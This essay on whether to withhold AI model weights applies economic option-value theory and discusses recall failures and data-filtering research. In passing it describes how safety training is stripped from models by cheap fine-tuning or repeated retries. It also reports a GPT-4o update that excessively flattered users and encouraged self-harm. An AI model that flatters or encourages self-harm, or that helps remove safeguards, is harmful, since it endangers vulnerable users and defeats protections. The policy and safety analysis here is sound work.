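# Irreversibility and option value in the case for withholding model weights

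## The argument and the terms it uses

A company that has trained a large AI model can keep it on its own servers and let people use it there, or publish it for anyone to download. Nobody can take back a model once the public has downloaded it, but a company that has kept its model private can still publish it later. Some people in AI policy therefore conclude that a developer in doubt should hold a powerful model back for a while, even one that is probably harmless, because waiting preserves a choice that publication would end. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*, and they have a body of theory about when it justifies delay.

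Withholding weights is not justified merely because it can be reversed and publication cannot. Publication does good as well as harm, and if another developer publishes something similar in the meantime, the delay loses some of the good without preventing the harm.

### Weights, open-weight release and hosted access

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets these numbers by running the model on an enormous quantity of examples and adjusting the numbers a little at a time, until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave roughly this definition in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, and added that performance also depends on the model's architecture and training data.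 The weights are what matter for the question of release because they are computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

Most people use Claude or ChatGPT through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. This is *hosted access*. The developer can see requests and refuse them, repair a safeguard that someone has found a way around, close an account, or retire the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs automated systems that screen requests for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. Users still get past the safeguards of hosted models, as NTIA noted, by clever wording or by retraining the model through the API where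 the developer allows it, but the developer can respond when they do.

In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download them. The training data and code may stay secret, which is why careful writers distinguish open-weight from open-source models. Downloaders can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on examples they choose, which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. A hospital can therefore use the model on patient records that never leave the building, and a university group can teach it a language the developer neglected, but someone else can train it to stop refusing to help with a cyberattack.

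The good and bad uses of open models come from the same properties. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five that set these models apart: broader access, easier customization, use on local machines, no way for the developer to rescind access, and little way to monitor use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists as a benefit of open weights that providers cannot change or retire a model once it is in use. A firm that builds a product on a hosted model may lose access to that model, a risk it avoids by keeping the weights on its own disk. For some users, irreversibility is therefore much of what they want from a release.

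*Withholding* here means not publishing the weights, whether or not the developer offers hosted access. Millions of people may use a withheld model every day, but they lose the benefits that require the weights themselves: privacy, independence from the supplier, deep modification, and some kinds of scientific research. NTIA described two intermediate approaches, giving weights only to vetted researchers and *staged release*, in which a developer widens access step by step so that risks can be noticed at one stage before the next begins.

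### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument for waiting has five premises.

1. Nobody can undo publication. Once strangers hold copies of the weights, the developer has no means of getting them back.
2. A developer can undo withholding, by publishing later.
3. Something that people learn during the delay could change the decision.
4. The option survives until then. When the information arrives, the developer's choice still makes a difference, because the public has not already obtained a *substitute*, a comparably capable model from another source.
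5. The expected gain from deciding with that information exceeds the *forgone benefit*, the good that the release would have done during the delay.

The conclusion is "wait".

The argument needs both premises. If premise 1 were false and developers could recall weights, the quickest way to learn about a model would be to publish it, watch what people did with it, and withdraw it if they did something terrible. Developers can't do this because downloaders can pass their copies on to one another. If premise 2 were false, both of the developer's options would be final, so finality would be no reason to prefer either.

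Premise 3 is the one that people most often leave out. An asymmetry between two actions is no reason to delay if nobody learns anything in the meantime, because the developer then makes the same decision on the same evidence, only later. The new information must also be able to change the decision. A safety test, for example, is a reason to wait only if at least one possible result would lead the developer to withhold the weights or publish them in a different form.

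Premise 4 concerns what other developers do. A developer may withhold its weights for a year and run excellent tests, only to find in the sixth month that a competitor has published a model just as good at the dangerous task. After that, its own decision makes very little difference. Premise 5 compares the value of the tests with the value of earlier access to the model, a question the first four premises leave open. One can grant that publication is final, that tests are informative and that no competitor is close, and still think the tests are worth less than a year of other people's use of the model.

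Premises 1 and 2 hold for practically every model, including the thousands of small ones that nobody worries about. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot justify withholding weights, since it would be an equally strong reason to withhold a model that sorts photographs of flowers. Whether the other three premises hold depends on the model and the date, so the argument can be sound for a given set of weights in March and unsound for the same weights in September.

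The option-value argument supports waiting to release a model's weights, which is a weaker conclusion than never releasing them. It applies to people who are unsure whether release is safe, including those who think it will probably turn out fine, because someone certain that the model is too dangerous has no use for an option to publish it, and someone certain that it is harmless should publish today. The reason to wait ends when the information arrives, a substitute becomes public, or the forgone benefit grows too large, and the developer should then publish unless the information was bad. A developer that says "not yet" without saying what it is waiting to find out is hard to distinguish from one that means "never", which companies selling hosted access have a commercial reason to prefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics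 have made this accusation against Anthropic.

People who decide about releases use the argument, but they tend to shorten it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, postponed an open-weight model planned for the following week to allow more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark's reason for such care, "This one can't be deprecated" (that is, retired). In its July 2026 post, AISI wrote that release permanently ends a developer's power to withdraw a model or control who uses it, and that for dangerous models it creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". NTIA observed in 2024 that published weights are difficult to "un-release", and that any restriction would therefore work best on models not yet published.

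All of these statements contain premise 1. Altman's decision also rests on premise 3, since he was waiting for test results. AISI also relied on something close to premise 4. On cyberattack tasks, it measured a *lag* of four to seven months between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one, and it treated those months as time for defenders to prepare. Strictly, that is an additional reason for delay, because a hospital that repairs its network during the lag is better off even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

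### Marginal risk

Judging how much a release matters requires comparing it with what people already have. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. The framing comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who found in 2024 that most studies of misuse had not clearly made this comparison.

If a library textbook explains how to culture a bacterium as well as a model does, the marginal risk of the model's ability is close to nil. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, summarises the six-step framework that Kapoor and colleagues built on this idea. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, assesses the defences that exist without them, gathers evidence of what open release would add, judges how hard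 the addition would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattack, biological weapons and disinformation, and concluded that the research at the time could not establish the marginal risk for most of them. The open models then were Llama 2 and its contemporaries, so that finding is no evidence about the models of 2026, but the six steps are less out of date.

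NTIA adopted the comparison and made it stricter. It counted as marginal only the risks that future releases would add to those from open-weight models already in circulation, reasoning that restrictions can do little about existing models. This is sensible for a regulator, but every release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could each add a little risk, pass the test each time, and together add a great deal. NTIA seems to have seen this danger, since it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

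The argument for waiting matters only when the marginal risk of a release is uncertain. If the risk is plainly negligible, new information would not prevent any significant harm, so premise 5 fails. If it is plainly enormous, the developer can refuse to release the weights without appealing to option value. NTIA pointed out that uncertainty is common because researchers mostly study models that are already out, and can learn little from them about the next, more capable one. It wrote that the evidence that would justify holding a model back might appear only after that model's release, "closed or open". Because this includes closed release, it leaves room for premise 3: a developer that offers hosted access can gather some of the evidence without releasing the weights.

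### The dispute in late 2026

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies premise 1. Kapoor and colleagues, who included people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, organisations with good reason to favour openness, state that "open release of model weights is irreversible". The public dispute is mostly about bans on open weights. In July 2026, after many technology companies had signed an open letter supporting open weights, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that his company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" (Amodei, 2026).

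NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that on 22 November Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since 2019 in order to have open models outlawed and stay in control. A few days earlier, Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* had argued that government restriction was the greater risk because of its consequences for innovation and liberty. These are objections to "never" and to letting the state decide. They bear on "wait" only through premise 5, by making the forgone benefit larger than the cautious side allows. According to *Media Monitor*, many experts favour a middle position, in which models start out closed and open up as confidence in their safety grows.

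Companies are moving both toward and away from open release. In early December 2026 Amazon released its first open-weight model, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports. The same week, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese publisher of open weights, set conditions under which it would not publish. It had surprised the world in January 2025 with a capable open-weight model, and its policy of 3 December 2026 was the first to name such conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval.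 The top tier covers models that reach the global frontier, and DeepSeek will not publish their weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its red lines.

The bottom tier applies marginal-risk reasoning in its simplest form, comparing a model with the best available substitute. The top tier amounts to "wait", but it usefully names the condition that would end the wait. Its weakness is that outsiders could not check whether a model had met that condition. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the company keeps the evidence in its internal records. The policy's status is also uncertain, because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. Guancha's reporters gave no reason for the removal and had to work from copies saved by others.

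## What cannot be undone after weights are published

Publishing model weights causes several permanent losses, some more important than others. The argument for waiting depends on that permanence making harm worse, and on the developer being able, in practice, to reverse a decision to withhold.

### Four powers a developer gives up

The most obvious loss is the power to recall copies. A developer can delete its files from Hugging Face, the website where most open models appear, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Some developers give up this power deliberately. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Licences are a weak substitute, because a developer can rarely enforce one against people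 it can't identify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibits.

The developer also loses control of the model's safeguards. A hosted model usually sits behind classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can supply such programs along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model itself are only slightly harder to remove. According to the same paper, people have already fine-tuned them away in thousands of open-weight text models. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't necessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattack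 tasks, the testers got past its occasional refusals by trying again a few times.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, points out that customers can cheaply remove a hosted model's refusals if the developer allows fine-tuning. In a 2024 experiment, researchers undid the safety training of an open model, Llama 2, and a hosted one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten training examples were enough, costing less than 20 cents on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI could then screen the examples customers submit or end the service, but Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

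Developers also cannot see how people use published weights on their own hardware. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the company argued, the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is hard to fault. When the developer cannot monitor use, harmful use may continue for a long time before anyone connects it to the model.

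The last loss is the power to patch or retire the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used through ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but it could not have made them. (June 2026 brought the suspension of another hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.)

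How much each loss matters depends on who has the model. A hospital running a faulty model would want a corrected one, so with well-meaning users the developer mostly needs a way to reach them. A criminal will keep whichever version works for him, so a patch won't help, and the developer instead needs the lost ability to detect his use and cut off his access.

### Attempts at recall

Companies have occasionally tried to get weights back. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown notices to websites including GitHub and Hugging Face. Some of the targeted pages came down, but copies kept circulating. Before the end of March, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA on laptops. That July, Meta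 published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Microsoft acted faster but was no more successful. In April 2024 one of its research teams published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten the toxicity testing Microsoft required before a release. People who had already downloaded the files uploaded them to Hugging Face again, and commercial hosting companies continued to offer the model. No great harm seems to have resulted, but because the team released the model before testing it, the test results could no longer change who had it.

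In late 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website it runs for trying out models. The weights stayed available for download, and removing them would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues accept that a takedown can make a model much less accessible, and most people won't go looking for one that has vanished from the usual places. But the people who will go looking are disproportionately the ones a developer worries about, so takedowns work worst against them. Researchers are also developing watermarks, which are identifying marks hidden in the weights. These might eventually help someone trace where a copy came from and assign blame, but they don't remove the copy.

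### Whether withholding can be undone

Premise 2 of the argument is that a developer who withholds weights can still publish them later, as OpenAI has done. In 2019 it was unsure whether its GPT-2 model would be useful for things like phishing emails, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages. After seeing no significant misuse, it published the full weights. Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, and OpenAI published it the following month as gpt-oss.

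In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API, partly because it could adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses, and partly, as it said at the time, because selling access would pay for its research. It has never published GPT-3's weights, although nothing technical prevented it and far stronger open models have been available for years. The premise that a developer can publish weights later therefore doesn't imply that it will, especially when it has a commercial motive not to.

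A developer can also lose the option to withhold weights without deciding to publish them. Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to a limited group, and one leak made them public. Weights shared with a thousand approved researchers are only as secure as the least careful researcher keeps them. However, releasing weights later doesn't recover the benefits lost during the delay, and a few effects of the delay are hard to reverse.

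### Irreversible actions and irreversible harms

An irreversible action need not cause irreversible harm. The full GPT-2 weights have been public since 2019 and nobody can withdraw them, but their release has not led to disaster. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety, since the models were becoming more capable.

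A model that its developer can switch off can also cause irreversible harm. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is right, a hosted model that OpenAI could monitor and correct led to a death. Restoring an older version of GPT-4o changed the answers people got afterwards, but it could not undo what anyone had already done on the model's advice.

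Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop people from repeatedly using the model to cause harm. Suppose that criminals use a model to defraud one pensioner a week, and that a month passes before anybody connects the frauds with the model. A developer that hosts the model can then close the criminals' accounts, after about four victims. If the weights are public, the frauds can continue until the criminals are caught or find a better tool, which might take two years and a hundred victims. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of the original image models cannot withdraw them.

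If one person uses a hosted model once to make a pathogen that starts a pandemic, closing that person's account afterward will make no difference. Being able to retire the model therefore does very little to prevent this kind of harm. Hosted access helps only if safeguards or monitoring stop the person beforehand. A developer that withholds the weights of a model it believes could cause a pandemic, but sells access to it, protects the public only as well as its filters work. The case for keeping weights private is clearest for harms that happen many times and leave traces, such as fraud and hacking. For a single catastrophe, it depends almost entirely on how much better a hosted model's safeguards are than none.

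### Hardware, ageing and later improvement

Copies of published weights may last indefinitely but not stay dangerous for that long. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest ones need machines that few people own. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and uses 104 billion of them at a time. The files total about 1.56 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators (specialised AI chips).

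Moonshot's figure of sixty-four is based on efficiency and is not the minimum, since the chipmaker AMD has tested a configuration that runs K3 on eight of its own accelerators. Buying eight is still expensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the chips for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much smaller model, at $200,000 or more, even with the weights compressed. Renting is much cheaper. At $4 an hour for one Nvidia H100, the price assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the eight chips that Llama 3.1 405B needs would cost less than $800 a day. The hardware requirement keeps a hobbyist from running such a model at home, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a criminal group with a few thousand dollars.

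Renting, however, involves a provider as well as a user. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer K3 at scale, and such companies can be identified and served with legal orders. NTIA similarly noted in 2024 that legal takedowns are more likely to work on large, heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. A model's size therefore preserves a little control after publication, at least in countries whose courts can reach the data centre. *Distilling* the model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it, weakens that control. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, and the version with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer, with some loss of ability.

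The risk from published weights can also fall over time. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are repaired, and once defenders have used it to find and fix flaws in their own code, old copies have less left to find. This doesn't apply to every danger. Facts about how to grow a virus, for example, don't go out of date in this way. More importantly, better models replace old ones. Once a stronger open-weight model is available, people who mean harm will use it instead, and the marginal risk from the old copies drops to almost nothing even though they still exist.

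Later users can make an old model better than it was on the day of release. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance well above the advertised level. They add that these hidden abilities are not well understood for open models. OpenAI concluded in its 2024 comment that anyone testing a model before open release should also test what a malicious person could turn it into. Tests of the unmodified model give a lower bound on what its copies will eventually be able to do.

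I don't think the ability to improve outdated models is enough to make every one of them a lasting risk, because the same improvements work on newer models, and an attacker would rather start from those.

An old model matters mainly when nothing better has replaced it. That can happen in one field, for instance if later developers remove biological data that an earlier one left in its training set, or in every field, if developers stop publishing. If every company adopted a rule like the top tier of DeepSeek's December policy, the strongest model already published would remain the strongest freely available, and other people would keep improving it for years. The last release before a general halt would matter far more than one in the middle of a long series, and nobody would know at the time that it was the last.

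### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

Publishing a model doesn't make a dangerous ability permanent if the model never had it. Two lines of research build on this idea to reduce what a release makes irreversible. In one, researchers filter the training data so that the model never reads the dangerous material. In the other, they try to make models *tamper-resistant*, meaning that it takes a lot of further training to restore what the developer removed.

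Attempts to remove knowledge from a model after training have mostly failed. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning undoes ordinary methods within dozens of steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), and that even the most resistant methods last only several hundred steps when independent testers attack them. Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms to find and discard documents related to biological threats, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The strictest filter discarded 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than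 ten times what the earlier methods withstood.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool, and no defence tested in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The filter could also be undone cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes AISI staff, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100, even with ten thousand steps of fine-tuning.

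Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences roughly as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The filter was fairly selective. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this took $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose steeply with model size, which is somewhat encouraging for developers of larger models.

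*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the most recent result, goes further than filtering. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. Once every 50 training steps, it also took a training step in reverse on some of the discarded documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then had to fine-tune the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone was threefold for the smallest model and twentyfold for the largest, so it seems to grow with scale.

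Two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model was trained on, and Kimi K3 is more than 2,500 times larger than any model Glarou and Jaggi tested. Honest users also lose something, since the suppressed model and the model with filtering alone both did worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

None of these prices would deter a government or a well-funded group. Whether they would deter anyone else depends on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and a suitable set of documents, and the estimate of under $100 assumes both. Medical papers and protein sequences are available to anyone, so the data in these experiments was easy to get. Filtering would be worth more where the missing material was hard to obtain. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the need for data is a serious obstacle. They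 also doubt that filtering suits abilities whose good and bad uses are intertwined, such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This is unfortunate because AISI measured such a short lag in cyberattack.

Filtering also has to happen before training. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through may have to train the model again from the beginning. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way around this that some researchers are developing, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training so that the developer can remove it afterwards. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one on its own servers for trusted users.

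## Option value and quasi-option value, with a worked example

Removing dangerous material from the training data reduces the risks that a release would make permanent but rarely eliminates them, so the developer of a capable model must still choose between releasing the weights now and waiting. Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s, first for wild land that development would destroy and later for factories whose cost a firm could not recover. They developed two measures of the value of waiting, which can give different figures for the same decision.

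### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer could publish a finished model's weights today. Period 1 is the next six months, which the developer could spend testing the model, and period 2 is everything afterwards. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and count good and harm to everybody, not just the developer's profit. Publishing today yields 10 in period 1. In period 2 it yields 60 if the model is benign (probability 0.7) and -100 if criminals find it very useful (probability 0.3). The example assumes for now that the tests will show which is true and that nobody else publishes a comparable model first.

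The developer has four policies to compare:

- Publish now: 10 + 0.7 × 60 - 0.3 × 100 = 22.
- Never publish: 0.
- Wait, run the tests, and publish only if the model is benign: 0.7 × 60 = 42.
- Wait six months without learning anything, then publish if that still looks worthwhile: 0.7 × 60 - 0.3 × 100 = 12.

An analyst using a plain cost-benefit test would compare 22 with 0 and recommend publishing. Waiting for the test results does almost twice as well as publishing now, because the developer gives up a benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 30. Waiting without tests is worse than publishing now, because the developer gives up the 10 and then takes the same gamble later.

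### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from the objection that studies of pollution had treated uncertain damage as certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year and called the result the "irreversibility effect". Both papers showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages, and ignores the chance of learning more, will develop too much land too soon.

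Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in simplified form. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development would yield in the first period, but learns what it would yield in the second only by the start of that period. The *quasi-option value* is the value of holding off when the planner will learn something, minus its value when the planner will not.

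In the release example, let X stand for what public weights would yield in period 2, which is either 60 or -100. A developer that has not yet published can always settle for 0 by never publishing. So

quasi-option value = E[max(0, X)] - max(0, E[X]),

where E means the expected value, or probability-weighted average. In the left-hand term the developer learns X and then picks the better action. In the right-hand term it has to pick one action for both cases. The figures are 42 - 12 = 30. The difference can never be negative, because a developer with extra information can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

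Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists were already using "option value" for something else. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value in the older sense depends on people's dislike of risk and can be positive or negative. For example, it could be the extra amount, above the expected benefit, that someone would pay to keep open a national park he might never visit. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on dislike of risk. The 30 in the example comes from plain averages, so a developer cannot dismiss it as excessive caution.

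Quasi-option value is also not quite the same as the value of the tests. A developer that is free to publish today can get 22 without the tests and 42 with them, so the tests are worth at most 20 to it. They are worth 30 only to a developer that will not publish during those six months. Fisher and Hanemann therefore describe quasi-option value as a value of information that is conditional on the planner not yet having taken the irreversible step. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) examines this distinction at greater length.

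Fisher and Hanemann also worked out a partly hypothetical case about corn. A remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco contained a wild relative of corn that might have helped breeders produce a perennial variety. Under their assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore have developed the land at once only if the first-period benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

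The first-period comparison also applies to the release example. If the developer would publish in period 2 even without learning anything, it expects the same period-2 benefits whether it publishes now or waits without learning. Waiting therefore loses only the 10 from period 1 and gains the 30 that learning is worth, for a net gain of 30 - 10 = 20.

### Real options

The other line of work came from finance. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Its owner can wait to see whether the share rises, and loses no more than the option's price if it falls. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can pay the building cost now or wait to see what happens to prices. Building uses up the right to wait. Economists call this right a *real option* because it concerns a real project rather than a financial security.

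Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel put this into mathematical form in 1986, for a firm that can invest at any time in a project whose value and cost both vary randomly. Their simulations showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the firm might do best to wait until the project was worth twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the theory to a wide audience in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

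The standard version in that book keeps the cost fixed. The firm should invest once the project's value reaches k/(k - 1) times its cost, where k is the positive solution of

½σ²k(k - 1) + (r - δ)k - r = 0.

Here σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year, r is the interest rate, and δ is the yearly return the firm misses by not owning the project yet. If σ is 20 per cent and r and δ are both 4 per cent, then k is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If δ rises to 8 per cent, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost. For model weights, δ corresponds to the benefit forgone by withholding them, so the theory accounts for the losses from delay as well as the value of caution.

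The analogy with a factory is imperfect. Publishing a file costs a developer almost nothing, but the developer cannot regain control of the file afterward, and if the release goes badly, most of the loss falls on other people. The analogy still holds in that the developer has a right it can use only once.

Dixit and Pindyck defined the value of this right as the firm's best payoff when it can invest now or wait and learn first, minus its best payoff when it must invest now or never. In the release example, this is max(22, 42) - max(22, 0) = 20.

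### How the two measures differ

For a time, economists disagreed about whether option value and quasi-option value were the same quantity. Fisher (1997) argued that they were formally equivalent, and Mensink and Requate published a correction in 2005. Traeger worked out the general relation in *What's the Option?* (2013), and a journal published his result as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

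Traeger explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has postponed the decision, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net gain from postponing it. To connect the two, he defined the *simple option value*, the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. He showed that acting now is the better choice only when its net present value is greater than these two values, quasi-option and simple, added together. In the example, the net present value is 22 and the sum is 30 + 12 = 42.

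The table below applies his formulas to the example, changing one number at a time.

| Case | Publish now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 22 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| Period 1 benefit is 25, not 10 | 37 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| Period 1 benefit is 35, not 10 | 47 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Chance of the bad state is 0.05, not 0.3 | 62 | 57 | 5 | 52 | 0 |
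| Chance of the bad state is 0.5, not 0.3 | -10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Good state yields 600, not 60 | 400 | 420 | 30 | 390 | 20 |

If the period 1 benefit rises to 35, publishing now is better than waiting. The quasi-option value is still 30, so even a large positive quasi-option value doesn't show that a developer should wait. The opposite mistake is possible when the period 1 benefit is 25. Publishing now is then worth 37, and someone who compared that only with the quasi-option value of 30 would publish, although waiting is better by 5. The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use for a yes-or-no decision, because any positive value means that waiting is better. Traeger also recommends it for such decisions, but thinks the quasi-option value is more useful for seeing where the gain comes from.

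Writers use these terms inconsistently. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the better of acting now and never acting. That gives 20 for the original example, while Traeger's definition gives 30. From here on, "quasi-option value" has Traeger's meaning, and "option value" means the net gain, which is 20 in the example.

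There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people in other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now, before learning more, came to over 75 per cent of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers to AI, but the Costa Rican one is a warning that a dispute about option value may really be a dispute about how good or bad the outcomes are.

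### Why only the bad state counts

In the last row of the table, the good outcome is ten times better and the gain from waiting is still 20. Some algebra shows why. Let b be the benefit during the wait, G the gain in the good state, L the loss in the bad state and p the probability of the bad state. Then

publish now = b + (1 - p)G - pL

wait and learn = (1 - p)G

and waiting is better by pL - b.

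The gain G cancels out because a developer that waits still collects it. Waiting only means giving up b and avoiding the expected loss pL, so its net value is pL - b, which in the original example is 0.3 × 100 - 10 = 20. In 1983 Ben Bernanke called this the *bad news principle*, meaning that whether a firm should commit now or wait depends on the possible bad news and not on the possible good news.

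If someone objects to a six-month delay in releasing a model's weights by describing the good the model will do over the next ten years, they are describing G, which the developer can still have after the delay. The relevant benefit is b, the good the release would do during those six months that a later release could not make up. Anyone arguing for the delay has to show that L is large and likely enough, and that the tests could detect it.

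Waiting can also be right for a model that is probably harmless. If the chance of the bad state were only 1 in 500 but the loss were 10,000, the expected loss would be 20, and waiting would still beat publishing by 10. Someone could abuse this arithmetic to delay every release forever, because a large enough loss can outweigh any forgone benefit, however small its probability. But the calculation counts the avoided loss as a benefit of waiting only if the tests would reveal the danger, so a test that cannot tell a 1-in-500 disaster from an ordinary model gives no reason to wait for its results.

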